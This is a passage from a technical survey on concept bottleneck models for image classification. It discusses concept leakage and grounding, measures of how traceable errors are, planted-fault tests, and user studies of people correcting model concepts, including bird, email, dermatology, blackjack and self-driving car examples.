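With species-wide labels, the model judged body, wing and tail concepts mostly from the head. Under these labels, any feature that identifies the species also predicts every concept, and the head identifies species well. With per-photograph labels, the model relied less on this shortcut but still located tails and legs poorly. A stricter test used concepts that share a description, such as a colour, but belong to different parts. The patch was closer to the right part 51.9% of the time with species-wide labels and 56.9% with per-photograph labels, where chance is 50%.

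They also blurred the relevant part and measured how far the concept's score fell. The patch-based model's scores, which run from −1 to 1, fell by 0.437 on average, compared with about 0.08 after blurring a random area. Blurring the head lowered the scores of head concepts by 0.755, while blurring other parts lowered the scores of those parts' concepts by only 0.135.

The concept embedding model's scores, which run from 0 to 1, fell by only 0.034 when the part was blurred, compared with 0.017 when a random area was blurred. But blurring the part changed the model's predicted species in 19.4% of cases. A user who compared the concept scores before and after would see almost nothing to explain the new prediction. The audit tested an assumption behind interventions, that a score depends on the part a person would inspect before correcting it, but it didn't test interventions directly.

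Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025) changed the attribute instead of hiding it. For *SUB*, they generated 38,400 realistic images of birds from 33 CUB species, each with one attribute replaced, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown. A standard independently trained model judged the relevant attributes correctly 95.9% of the time on ordinary CUB photographs. On the altered birds, it detected the new attribute only 40.8% of the time and still reported the old one 48.4% of the time. For the yellow-crowned blue jay, it predicted exactly the concept values of an ordinary blue jay. None of the ten models tested, some of them trained on per-photograph labels, detected the new attribute more than 45.7% of the time, while people did so 94% of the time. Generated images may confuse a detector in other ways, but that wouldn't easily explain why it kept reporting the replaced attribute.

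Models that take their concepts from CLIP may have the same problem. In a multiple-choice version of the test, CLIP and five similar image-text models picked the new attribute 39% to 47% of the time. Guessing would give 9%, and people scored 92%.

Alshami and colleagues consistently found weak grounding in five kinds of supervised bottleneck model, tested on CUB and two datasets of objects with labelled parts. One remedy is to compute each concept only from features inside the relevant part. *What You See Is What You Certify* (2026) tests this with certificates, which are guarantees that take concept values as premises. The certificates were still wrong 13.8% of the time on concept combinations absent from training. The method masks features from a late layer, where information from other parts of the image may already have mixed in.

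### The case for some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues in his position paper that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake. He would let the extra information through and control where it goes, because concept lists for real tasks are nearly always incomplete and users are unlikely to accept a large loss of accuracy.

He calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. Both conditions rest on the assumption that each concept's representation Ĉᵢ has a part C̄ᵢ that an intervention overwrites and a remainder Rᵢ that it leaves unchanged. R stands for all the remainders together, X for the image, Y for the label and C for the true concepts. The subscript −i means every concept except i.

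- **Sufficiency:** I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C). The remainders hold everything that the image reveals about the label beyond the concepts.
- **Localisation:** I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ). The part that an intervention overwrites adds as much information about the label as the true concept would.

The "black wings" score in the raven example fails the second condition because the number a user overwrites also holds the information about gloss.

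His main example is the bird classifier described earlier, which has 22 concepts and 500 unnamed units and is far more accurate than a model with very little leakage. The two models detected the named concepts about equally well, with average AUCs of 93.7% and 93.9%. For each species, he compared the five largest label-predictor weights in the two models. An average of 4.31 of the five were the same, close to the 4.45 for two low-leakage models with different random starting values. Without the training penalty for wrong answers given the true concepts, the overlap was only 2.01.

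This is good evidence that the leaky model uses the named concepts in much the same way as the strict one, but it doesn't show how much of each answer those concepts determine. If each of the 500 unnamed units adds 0.01 to a species' total, together they add 5 points, which could outweigh all the named concepts.

Another of his experiments shows that a successful correction is weak evidence that a score measures the concept it is named after. He trained an ordinary network with the same penalty but no separate training on concepts, and treated 22 of its internal units as concept scores. The network learned to respond to corrections even though those units didn't form a bottleneck and matched the concepts only moderately well, with an average AUC of 80.8%.

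Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage can do harm, but he objects to the general claim that it makes a model uninterpretable. He considers that claim untestable unless its proponents define interpretability. He also points out that a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions either if the concept list is incomplete. In that case, he thinks a partial explanation from a more accurate model is the better choice.

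Parisini and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion for high-risk uses, advising against a concept-based model if the listed concepts can't support the task and no more are available. Their example is a model that recommends cancer treatment from local biopsies, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't one of the listed concepts, so the model may learn to encode signs of spread in the tumour-grade score. A doctor who corrects the grade would then unknowingly change the information about spread too.

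### Tracing an error under each view

Suppose a model errs by a margin of 2, of which 0.5 comes from a misjudged wing colour and 1.5 from information that isn't on the concept list. If the extra information is hidden in the wing-colour score, the formula attributes the whole margin to wing colour. If it passes through separate unnamed units, the formula attributes 0.5 to wing colour and 1.5 to those units. The user learns that the concepts explain only a quarter of the margin, but not what explains the rest. A strict bottleneck would exclude the extra information and prevent this error, but the model would make other errors wherever it needed the missing information, and no listed concept would be the cause of those errors.

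On Parisini and colleagues' view, a user should therefore trust an attribution only if leakage is low, and should check the scores of individual concepts because leakage can be concentrated in a few. On Espinosa Zarlenga's view, a user can accept an unexplained remainder if the model keeps it separate from the named concepts. Saralajew and colleagues agree with him that leakage can be benign, but want developers to identify the source of any extra accuracy before crediting it to the concepts.

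Keeping the leaked information separate does not improve grounding. Espinosa Zarlenga sets shortcuts aside as a general problem of neural networks, and his bird models learned from species-wide labels, so both the leaky and the strict model could have scored wing concepts from the head. Testing for this requires changing the image, for instance by covering the beak and checking whether the "curved beak" score falls. The photograph that the model got wrong may be a poor test, because if the score is already low, covering the beak may barely change it, whether the detector missed this particular beak or never uses beaks. Photographs with a correctly high score give a clearer answer.

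## How can traceability be measured?

A model's errors can be hard to trace even when its concepts are well grounded, for instance because each answer depends on hundreds of concepts. Researchers usually measure traceability indirectly, by how short an explanation is, how much the output changes when someone edits the concepts, or how readable people find the result. A model can do well on all of these measures while the cause of an error stays hidden. A more direct test is to plant a fault in a known concept and record whether a person or method finds it, but few researchers have done this.

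### The size of an explanation

A user can check five concepts by hand, but not five hundred. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, therefore count how many concepts a linear label predictor uses for each class. Their number of effective concepts (NEC) is

NEC = (1/C) Σᵢ Σⱼ 1{wᵢⱼ ≠ 0}

C is the number of classes and wᵢⱼ is class i's weight for concept j. The term 1{wᵢⱼ ≠ 0} is 1 if the weight is nonzero and 0 otherwise. In the first raven and crow example, each species has three nonzero weights, so NEC is 3.

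They recommend training models to an NEC of 5 before comparing them. Showing users only the top five concepts of a model that uses many more is not a substitute. When the researchers kept only the five largest weights for each bird species in CUB, 49% of the label-free model's predictions changed, as did 81% of the *Language in a Bottle* model's. Only 0.12% of their own model's predictions changed, because it already averaged five weights per species and few were deleted.

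Srivastava and colleagues also use the limit to control leakage. They prove that a bottleneck of meaningless concepts can work as well as the original network's features if it has enough of them. Suppose the network describes each image with d features, and each of k "concepts" is a random mixture of those features. A linear predictor on the mixtures can then imitate any linear classifier on the features, with an expected squared error of at most

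λ(1 − k/d)‖w‖² if k < d, and 0 if k ≥ d.

Here ‖w‖ is the length of the imitated classifier's weight vector, and λ is the variance of the features in the direction where they vary most. Accuracy alone is therefore weak evidence of whether the concepts mean anything. The table shows accuracy at an NEC of 5.

| Dataset and image network | Random mixtures | Label-free model | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
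| CUB, CLIP | 25.4% | 31.4% | 60.4% |
| CUB, ResNet-18 | 68.9% | 53.5% | 75.8% |
| ImageNet, CLIP | 18.0% | 52.9% | 59.7% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 41.5% | 60.3% | 73.2% |

The limit usually keeps the random mixtures' scores well below those of the real concepts. But with ResNet-18 on CUB, the random mixtures beat the label-free model's named concepts by 15 points.

Even a very short explanation can be uninformative. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) replaced the concepts in VLG-CBM with random words. On CUB, the model came close to the ordinary network's accuracy of 76.7% with only one or two words per prediction. This happened because VLG-CBM assigns each concept to certain classes and looks for it only in images of those classes. Learning a word that is marked present only in pictures of ravens is nearly the same as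 learning to recognise ravens. When the researchers annotated every concept across all images, accuracy fell substantially for both random words and real concepts.

They also propose counting concepts for each image instead of each class. With three classes, an NEC of 5 allows at most 15 concepts in total, which may be too few if a class is varied. Pictures of pineapples, for example, include both peeled fruit and fruit in a field. To find the number of contributing concepts, they rank the concepts by the size of weight times score and count how many it takes to reach a set share of the total, such as 95%. In the raven and crow example, the crow's contributions were 2.1, 0.9 and 0.8. The first two make up 79% of the total, so it takes all three to reach 95%.

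A short list of concepts can make an error easy to find. One of De Santis and colleagues' models misclassified a skin lesion as basal cell carcinoma after wrongly detecting "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests", and setting that concept to zero corrected the prediction. Missed concepts are harder to find because a list of the largest contributions can leave them out, as with the striped chest in the earlier bird example. An error also involves both the predicted class and the correct one, so at an NEC of 5 a user may have to compare about ten concepts.

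### Accuracy against concepts corrected

An intervention curve shows how accuracy changes as a user corrects more concepts. The researcher corrects the first k concepts for each test image and plots the accuracy for k = 0, 1, 2 and so on. A steep rise means a few corrections repair many errors.

The curve depends on the order of the corrections as well as on the model. Koh and colleagues, who introduced such curves for these models, corrected groups of bird attributes in random order. In Shin and colleagues' tests on CUB, halving the error took more than three times as many corrections in random order as it did when starting with the most uncertain concepts. Zhang and colleagues' ranking relies on the true label, so it gives a steeper curve than a user could achieve.

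Skirzyński and colleagues turn these curves into two practical measures. *Gain* is the model's accuracy after corrections minus the accuracy of an ordinary network. *WorkSaved* is for models that leave uncertain cases to a person:

WorkSaved = share of inputs the model decides − average share of concepts a person checks

Their Sudoku results at the higher resolution, described earlier, imply the following values.

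| Checks on each undecided board | Boards decided | Average share of concepts checked | WorkSaved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.8% | 0% | 79.8% |
| Up to 3 concepts | 84.0% | at most 2.2% | at least 81.8% |
| All 27 concepts | 91.6% | 20.2% | 71.4% |

Checking everything lets the model decide the most boards but saves the least work. An intervention curve alone would not show this, because it doesn't subtract the work of checking.

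A rise in accuracy can also hide new errors. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 images right, and a round of corrections fixes 15 wrong answers but makes 5 right answers wrong. Accuracy rises from 70% to 80%. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* reports the two effects separately. "Error correction" is the share of wrong answers that become right, here 50%, and "collateral damage" is the share of right answers that become wrong, here about 7%.

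In a control experiment from the same paper, the researchers shuffled the concepts so that each score received another concept's correction, while each image kept the same number of positive concepts. Accuracy was 87.1% on ImageNet and 83.2% on CUB with matched corrections, compared with 81.1% and 53.5% with shuffled ones. The gap is evidence that the benefit depends on which concept receives which value, not just on overwriting scores.

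A correction can work without fixing the cause of the error. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes classifiers that turn an image into a caption and then classify the text. For images from the 20 classes with the most errors, the researchers added the top-ranked concept of the true class to each caption. Accuracy rose from 60.6% to 72.8% on a set of flower photographs and from 62.3% to 75.2% on CIFAR-100, a set of small everyday images. But they chose the concept using the true class rather than a mistake in the caption, and such a strong hint about the answer can correct an error whatever its cause.

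Correcting a real mistake can also make the prediction worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a knee's true severity grade is 2. The detector misses bone spurs worth one grade, but an unnamed part of the model has learned to add 0.8 for X-rays of this kind, so the prediction is 1.8. Correcting the spurs raises it to 2.8 because the 0.8 remains, and the error grows from 0.2 to 0.8. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) proves that the harm from such corrections has no upper limit, even for models that exactly meet Espinosa Zarlenga's localisation condition for benign leakage and come arbitrarily close to meeting the sufficiency condition. A flat or falling curve is therefore weak evidence that the corrected concepts were right to begin with.

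### Confidence against concepts deleted

Deletion curves don't require true concept values. The researcher ranks the concepts by their importance to an answer, sets their scores to zero one after another, and plots how the model's confidence or accuracy falls. A suppression curve is similar but lowers the scores, not necessarily to zero. If the ranking is good, the curve drops quickly.

*FaCT* uses this test to check its concept contributions. Each layer of the network acts as a weighted sum with no added constants, and the weights change from image to image. The researchers insert a sparse autoencoder, also without constants, to produce the concepts. Each class score is then an exact sum of concept contributions, even when several layers lie between the concepts and the answer.

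One experiment compared three rankings of the same concepts on 400 ImageNet images from 50 classes. The first ranking used the exact contributions. The second used saliency, which measures how strongly the score responds to a small change in a concept. The third used Sobol indices, which measure how much of the variation in the output each concept explains when many concepts are varied at random. Deleting concepts in order of their exact contributions reduced both the top class's score and overall accuracy fastest. Computing the Sobol indices also took more than 32,000 runs of the network per image.

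At an early layer, removing just a few concepts made accuracy collapse. The researchers traced this to a small set of "always-on" concepts that contribute to every decision, which they suspect represent the average image. When they protected these concepts from deletion, accuracy no longer collapsed suddenly, but the exact contributions still gave the steepest curve. Because these concepts matter a great deal to every answer, right or wrong, their importance can't explain why the model got a particular image wrong.

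Deletion can also suggest the wrong cause. The table uses the earlier example of the bird with the missed chest stripes, where the margin was 2.05 in favour of the wrong species.

| Concept | Margin after setting the score to 0 | Margin after correcting the score |
|---|---|---|
| striped chest | 2.65 | −0.35 |
| white throat | 1.15 | 2.15 |
| crested head | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| plain sides | 0.85 | 0.85 |

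Deleting "plain sides" lowers the margin most, so a good deletion curve would start with it. Deleting "striped chest" makes the error worse, even though it is the only concept whose correction alone repairs the answer. Deletion tests which concepts support an answer, and a concept the model missed does not support it.

*FaCT*'s example of an error has a related limitation. The model classified a basketball picture as volleyball. Concepts resembling "ball", "jerseys" and "limbs" contributed to both classes, while other concepts contributed to only one. The shared concepts help explain why the classes are easy to confuse, but the ball and jerseys really are in the picture, and deleting them would lower both sports' scores.

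### Readability and the Clarity measure

An explanation may be short and accurately reflect the model's computation, yet list attributes that the image doesn't contain. Panousis and Marcos (2026), in *Clarity*, combine three quantities to penalise this. Sparsity is the share of concepts that are inactive for an image, precision is the share of active concepts that annotators also marked as present, and accuracy is the share of correct labels. Clarity is their harmonic mean:

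Clarity = 3 / (1/sparsity + 1/precision + 1/accuracy)

A harmonic mean stays low if any one of its parts is low. The table compares two models on CUB, one that learned its concepts from annotations and one that took them from CLIP.

| Source of concepts | Accuracy | Sparsity | Precision | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotations | 77.5% | 96.6% | 53.8% | 0.72 |
| CLIP | 83.2% | 83.7% | 15.3% | 0.33 |

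The CLIP model was more accurate, but about 85% of its active concepts didn't match the annotations. For a photograph of a cactus wren, the high-Clarity model selected 12 concepts, 6 of them correct, while the high-accuracy model selected 27, only 2 of them correct.

Annotators had marked 34 concepts for that wren, so even the better model left out 28 of them. This doesn't lower its precision, which counts only the concepts a model selects. A detector's failure to spot a striped chest therefore doesn't directly lower Clarity, unless it also changes the label. The annotations are also noisy, so some of the "incorrect" concepts may be right.

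Panousis and Marcos tested the measure on 50 people recruited online. They collected the active concepts of eight models for 100 bird photographs, and each participant saw 30 of the 800 resulting sets. The display listed up to 70 concepts, with numbers and colours showing how much each one supported or opposed the model's answer. Using only these concepts, participants judged whether the model had classified the bird correctly, on a scale from −2 ("almost sure it's wrong") to 2 ("almost sure it's right"). The researchers call a model's average rating its trust score.

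Across the eight models, trust correlated with Clarity at 0.97 and with precision alone at 0.94, a difference that means little with so few models. Its correlation with the models' accuracy was −0.47, which is not statistically significant but gives no sign that people trusted more accurate models more. Models trained on annotations averaged 0.79, and models using CLIP averaged −0.03.

These results are good evidence that people trust explanations made of plausible concepts. They do not show whether that trust was deserved, because the researchers report average ratings and not how often participants were right. Participants also did not have to name a faulty concept. If a model gets a bird wrong for one bad reason among eleven good ones, a readable list might even make the error harder to notice.

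*FaCT* also includes a readability measure that needs no annotations. It uses DINOv2, a general-purpose image network, to check whether a concept highlights similar things in different images, and subtracts the result for random highlights. In a study with 38 volunteers, every participant's ratings of the concepts correlated positively with this score, and for 20 of them the correlation exceeded 0.7. But the measure uses only the 5% of images that activate a concept most strongly, so it would normally leave out images where the detector misses the concept, because the activation there is weak.

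### Planting a fault

Researchers rarely know for certain what caused an error on real data, but they do know the cause when they have planted the fault themselves. Skirzyński and colleagues reviewed 123 papers on concept bottleneck models and found that 72 used the CUB dataset. The ten most common datasets all have noisy, missing or subjective concept labels.

The test has four steps:

1. Choose a concept and introduce a fault, for example by corrupting its training labels or changing its weight.
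2. Find images that the model gets wrong because of the fault, and confirm that it gets them right without it.
3. Have a method or a person, who doesn't know which concept is faulty, rank the suspects.
4. Record how often the culprit is among the first k concepts named, and how many concepts they had to inspect to find it.

The kind of fault affects how informative a traceability test is, and the test is more informative when the method has to decide which concepts to check. If a researcher overwrites one concept score and then supplies all the true concept values, the method can find the error just by comparing the two lists.

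Abid and colleagues carried out the most thorough published test of this kind, although they used ordinary image classifiers rather than concept bottleneck models. They trained 20 models to recognise five kinds of animal. In each model's training data, one animal always appeared with the same unrelated concept. For example, if dogs always appeared with snow, the model learned to rely on snow to recognise dogs. They then showed that model photographs of dogs without snow and examined the ones it misclassified.

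The method represents each concept as a direction in the network's internal activity. It searches for a small combination of concept changes that would produce the right answer, without adding any concept that is already present. If adding snow would make the network recognise the dog, "snow" gets a high score. The researchers counted how often the planted concept had one of the three highest scores among 150 concepts.

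| Method | Planted concept in top three | Typical rank |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 2% | 82.7 |
| Sensitivity to a small change in the concept | 0.3% | 76.5 |
| CoCoX, an earlier counterfactual method | 73% | 4.6 |
| Adding one concept at a time | 91% | 2.0 |
| Full method | 95% | 1.85 |
| Full method on a model without the fault | 4% | 32.3 |

(The typical rank is the median for each of the 20 models, averaged over the models.)

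The last row is a control, using a model without the fault. If the method named snow for any picture of a dog, it would have named it for this model too. It rarely did, so the 95% reflects what the faulty models had learned. The control's typical rank of 32 is still well above the middle of the list, which suggests that the method ranks the planted concepts somewhat higher than average even without a fault.

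The planted faults were severe, since every training image of the affected animal contained the extra concept. Abid and colleagues report that the method can also detect weaker correlations. When the concept responsible was missing from the list, the method identified related ones, which could help or mislead a user. The researchers also planted a fault in an image instead of the training data, by gradually turning a green apple grey. As the network's confidence that the picture showed a Granny Smith fell, the score for "greenness" rose.

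For concept bottleneck models, the evidence is much thinner. *Concept Bottleneck Language Models For protein design* (2024) describes a model that generates proteins using concepts such as aromaticity, a property that depends on certain amino acids. The researchers deliberately scaled the aromaticity values badly in training, which made the concept very hard to learn. They looked for the problem in the weights linking aromaticity to the amino acids, and confirmed that changing the concept no longer controlled the output. But they tested only one fault, and they already knew where to look for it. Konforti and colleagues tested whether their clusters recovered known groups of difficult images, which is a different task from finding a faulty concept.

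No published planted-fault test appears to compare flat models with hierarchical ones.

### Allowing for lucky guesses

Suppose a researcher plants 20 faults, one at a time. A method ranks the faulty concept first in 11 cases, second or third in 5, and lower in 4. Its hit rate is 11/20 = 55% with one guess and 16/20 = 80% with three. With only 20 faults, these figures are imprecise, and a 95% confidence interval for the 80% rate runs from about 58% to 92%.

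How impressive 80% is depends on the number of candidates. Three random guesses find the culprit 3/112 = 2.7% of the time among 112 concepts, but 3/12 = 25% of the time among 12. One way to adjust for this is to calculate how much of the possible improvement over chance the method achieved:

adjusted hit rate = (hit rate − chance) / (1 − chance)

| Candidates | Chance with three guesses | Hit rate | Adjusted hit rate | Average checks in random order |
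|---|---|---|---|---|
| 112 | 2.7% | 80% | 79% | 56.5 |
| 12 | 25% | 80% | 73% | 6.5 |

The adjustment also applies to real results. Abid and colleagues examined 150 side-view X-rays that a model trained only on frontal views had misclassified. Their method ranked "lateral view" as the most harmful concept in every case. They name six concepts for this task. If those were the only candidates, a random first guess would have been right about 17% of the time, compared with 0.7% if there had been 150 candidate concepts.

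The adjusted hit rate measures how much better than chance a method locates the fault, but a user may care more about the work of finding it. A list of 12 concepts is easier to search than a list of 112, even at random, and the adjustment removes that advantage. A comparison between designs should therefore report the number of concepts inspected as well as the adjusted hit rate. It also has to count every concept that could be at fault. If a hierarchical model has 12 concepts at each branching, chance is 25% only when the user already knows which branching went wrong. Otherwise the concepts at the other branchings are candidates too, and checking them is part of the search.

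## Do people find the faulty concept?

To trace an error by hand, a person has to compare the model's concepts with the image, notice which ones are wrong and work out which of those changed the answer. User studies rarely test all three steps. In their study of the Clarity measure, for example, Panousis and Marcos did not ask people which concept was wrong. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which researchers let people change a model's concepts and recorded the changes.

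### Emails and sparrows

*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports two such experiments, with 705 participants and 6,959 classifications in total. In the first, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent, and in the second, 342 people judged whether a photograph showed a Le Conte's sparrow or a Savannah sparrow. The researchers expected the emails to be familiar to participants but their concepts to be partly a matter of opinion. The birds were unfamiliar, but anyone could look for their markings.

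Each model had six concepts, three for each class:

| Class | Concepts that point to it |
|---|---|
| Fraudulent email | problem alert, time pressure, attachment interaction |
| Legitimate email | update notification, operational tone, reply request |
| Le Conte's sparrow | warm-coloured eyebrow, warm-coloured chest, plain sides |
| Savannah sparrow | crested head, white throat, striped chest |

Participants received no support, the model's answer, the answer with its concepts, or the answer with concepts they could change. Each concept appeared as a box, blue if the model had detected it and grey if not. In the last group, clicking a box switched the concept on or off and updated the model's answer. Participants were told which class each concept pointed to and asked to correct concepts they disagreed with, even if they accepted the answer. The boxes did not show how strongly the model had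 detected a concept.

Everyone classified ten items, of which the model got eight right and two wrong. Nobody learned during the task whether their answers were correct, but the five most accurate people in each group earned a £5 bonus.

### Most concept errors went uncorrected

| | Emails | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong concepts that people changed | 22% | 33% |
| Correct concepts that people changed | 9% | 5% |
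| People who never changed a concept | 36% | 35% |

People changed wrong concepts more often than correct ones, so they noticed some of the errors. But they left 78% of the wrong email concepts and 67% of the wrong bird concepts unchanged. This is only partly because some people never changed anything. If everyone saw a similar number of errors, the people who made changes corrected about 34% of the wrong email concepts they saw (22/0.64) and 51% of the wrong bird concepts (33/0.65).

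How well people's changes locate errors also depends on how many concepts are wrong. Each person saw 60 concept values, six for each of ten items. If ten of those values were wrong, the average person would, with emails, have corrected 2.2 of them and changed 4.5 correct ones, so two in three changes would have been to correct values. With birds, the average person would have corrected 3.3 wrong values and changed 2.5 correct ones.

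These rates are an imperfect measure of what people noticed. The instructions also invited participants to change concepts to see how the answer responded, so a change wasn't always a correction. Some participants may have noticed an error and left it uncorrected. The rates also combine items the model classified correctly and incorrectly, so they don't show how often people corrected the concept behind a wrong answer.

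Some of the errors are also debatable. A language model annotated the emails, and when two of the researchers independently judged the concepts in the selected emails, they agreed only 74% of the time, compared with 90% for the birds.

The bird concepts had a different problem, because the researchers renamed some of them. The detector behind "crested head" had learned the CUB attribute "brown crown", and the one behind "warm-coloured eyebrow" had learned the colour of the nape. A participant who looked for a tuft of feathers was therefore not checking what the detector had learned. These two detectors were also the least accurate. Their reported precision and recall imply that each was wrong on about half or more of the 59 test images of the two species.

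### When changing concepts helped

The table shows how often participants gave the right answer. The model alone was right 80% of the time.

| Support | Emails | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Model's answer | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and changeable concepts | 83% | 83% |

With emails, all three kinds of support improved accuracy, and the differences between them were not significant. With birds, only the two groups that saw concepts did significantly better than people without support, but not significantly better than people who saw just the answer. Letting people change the concepts as well as see them raised accuracy by at most one percentage point.

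Seeing the concepts helped people resist some of the email model's mistakes. When its answer was wrong, people who saw fixed concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the answer.

The comparison with unsupported participants is less reliable in the bird study. The researchers excluded 38% of the people they recruited for it, mostly for failing attention checks, and two-thirds of those failures were in the group without support. They then assigned the last 151 recruits to particular groups to fill them. The results did not change when the researchers analyzed only the first 400 recruits, whom they had assigned at random.

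Among people who could change concepts, accuracy on emails was 82% when they changed at least one concept and 83% when they changed none. On birds, it was 88% with changes and 79% without. Leaving out the people who never changed a concept raised the group's accuracy on birds from 83% to 86%. People who saw only the answer scored 79%, and the difference between 86% and 79% was just large enough to be statistically significant.

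This is weaker evidence than the comparison between whole groups, because people chose whether to make changes. Bogani and colleagues acknowledge that the active participants may have been more motivated. They doubt that this explains the whole improvement, since leaving out inactive participants did not produce a comparable gain with emails. But motivation might matter more in an unfamiliar task. Among people who changed at least one concept during the bird study, accuracy was higher on the photographs where they made changes, so the gap isn't only a difference between active and inactive people. However, they may have made changes mainly on photographs where the markings were easy to see.

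The researchers attribute the different results to the difficulty of the bird task and the clarity of its concepts. Another possible explanation is that even perfect corrections would have done little for the email model's overall accuracy. When the label predictors were given the annotated concept values instead of the detector's, the email model's accuracy rose only from 92.3% to about 93%, while the bird model's rose from 81.4% to 100%.

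That 100% is another case of the lookup effect described earlier. The researchers picked six concepts whose annotations differ between the two species, so correcting all six amounts to naming the species.

### Concept errors and trust

The researchers expected that seeing concept errors might make people trust a model less. Overall trust, measured with eight statements, did not differ significantly between the supported groups in either study. When the researchers left out people who never changed a concept, the groups did differ on the statement that the system can perform the task better than a novice. On a seven-point scale, people who had changed concepts gave this statement a median of 3.5 for emails and 4 for birds, while people who saw only the answer gave it 4 and 5. Working with the concepts may have shown people the model's weaknesses, but people who already doubted the model may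 also have been more inclined to change concepts.

In a further analysis of birds that the model had classified correctly, people who could see but not change the concepts tended to reject the correct answer more often when there were more concept errors. People who could change the concepts showed no such tendency. The difference between the groups was statistically significant, though neither trend was significant by itself. If the effect is real, people sometimes treat a harmless concept error as a sign that the answer is wrong.

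### Dermatologists and blackjack players

*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) describes two smaller studies that gave people a slider for each concept. In the first, 12 dermatology experts each classified ten skin images as melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a benign growth. The model used 22 concepts and was right on 70% of the images.

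Seven of the experts made 93 changes in total. Furby and colleagues classed 48 of these as error corrections, because the expert moved a concept once, to nearly 0 or 1. They classed the rest as exploration. This classification depends on how the slider moved, so a change could count as an error correction even if the original value was right. Only 14 of the 93 changes altered the model's answer.

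On images where the experts changed no concepts, they agreed with the model 82% of the time, which the researchers interpret as too much trust in a model with 70% accuracy. Where they changed concepts, they agreed with the model's original answer 66% of the time. But the experts may have left the concepts unchanged on images where the model was clearly right. Experts who made changes were 78.6% accurate, and those who made none were 78.0% accurate.

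In the second study, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with a model that suggested moves. Its concepts were properties of the cards, such as the total of the player's hand. Half the participants had a model trained on a deck whose aces and sevens looked different from those in the game, so it misread particular cards, much like a model with a planted fault. This model was 81.3% accurate, compared with 98.9% for the normal model.

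Twenty-three of the 52 players who had sliders used them. Of the 159 changes to the faulty model, 72 corrected errors, compared with only 11 of the 84 changes to the normal one. Players also made fewer changes over time when the concepts were right, but continued to make about two per hand when some were wrong. They evidently noticed that something was wrong with the faulty model. The study measures whether the concepts became more accurate overall, but not how often a player's first change was to the misread card, so it doesn't show how often players found the fault.

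In both studies, people's changes mostly made the concepts more accurate without improving the model's answers. The exception was the faulty blackjack model, whose accuracy rose or stayed the same. Furby and colleagues suggest that the models weigh concepts differently than people do. For example, a player could correct a card that had little influence on the suggested move.

The groups were small, with 13 players in each version of the blackjack study, so the evidence is limited. Bogani and colleagues also criticise using sliders for concepts that are either true or false, because it's unclear what a middle value means. The experts had no patient histories or high-quality diagnostic images, and the study had no group of experts working without the model.

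### How many concepts people can check

Bogani and colleagues used only six concepts because earlier work had shown that long lists are hard to use. In that work, *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) showed images to 125 people recruited online and asked them to mark each concept on a list as present or absent.

| Concepts listed | Present concepts that people recognised | Median time per image |
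|---|---|---|
| 8 | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds |
| 16 | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds |
| 32 | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds |

With 32 concepts, people overlooked 43% of those that the annotations marked as present. This matters most when the detector misses a concept, such as the striped chest in the earlier example, because a user who also overlooks the stripes will see nothing wrong with the model's list. People took longer over longer lists but spent less time on each concept, about 1.4 seconds with 32 concepts and 2.2 seconds with eight. At 1.4 seconds each, checking the 112 concepts of the standard bird model would take more than two and a half minutes per photograph.

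The participants also saw how the concepts added up to a score for each of four classes. The class that scored highest on the concepts they had marked matched the model's answer about 64% of the time, regardless of the list's length. People who saw example images from each class instead of concepts predicted the model's answer 60% of the time and took only 11.6 seconds per image.

When Ramaswamy and colleagues asked people to choose between shorter explanations and ones that matched the model more often, 82% preferred explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and 6% preferred 64. The participants had little machine learning experience, and the researchers note that developers looking for a fault might accept longer lists.

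### Why a self-driving car stopped

Concepts can also help people predict what a system will do. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024) tested this on a real car. The team, from MIT and the self-driving company Motional, published the study in *Nature* in September 2026. Their method, the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net), puts a concept detector in the middle of the neural network that plans the car's path. The last part of the planner then has to use concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist". A display also shows these concepts to the driver.

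Tomov (2026), in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, describes a test in which the car repeatedly stopped near a traffic cone. The driver assumed that the cone was the reason, but the car still stopped after the researchers removed it. The display showed that the planner was responding to a stopped vehicle that didn't exist.

In another test, an emergency braking system stopped the car for a cyclist. The explanations showed that the planner was not taking the cyclist into account. After noticing this, the driver became more cautious around the cyclist.

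MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* reports that the explanations significantly improved people's predictions of the car's behaviour in larger online studies with driving scenes from Las Vegas.

People can predict a car's behaviour without finding the fault behind it. A driver who blames the cone will correctly predict that the car will stop beside it, and will be wrong only when the cone is gone. A driver who knows that the planner ignores cyclists can expect late, hard braking without knowing why it ignores them. Even the published accounts disagree about the fault. MIT News attributes the problem to a model that was not properly configured to detect the cyclist, while Tomov writes that the car detected the cyclist properly but the planner didn't base its decisions on that. Only follow-up analysis confirmed that the backup system had braked.

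## How does a hierarchy of classes locate an error?

A class hierarchy gives a user a place to start looking for an error, which is not obvious from a flat list of concepts. At the first branching, the model chooses between broad groups, such as animals and vehicles. At later branchings, it chooses between smaller groups, and finally between single classes. If the model mistakes a cat for a deer, it chose correctly between animals and vehicles, so the user can skip the concepts behind that choice.

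### Decision trees without concepts

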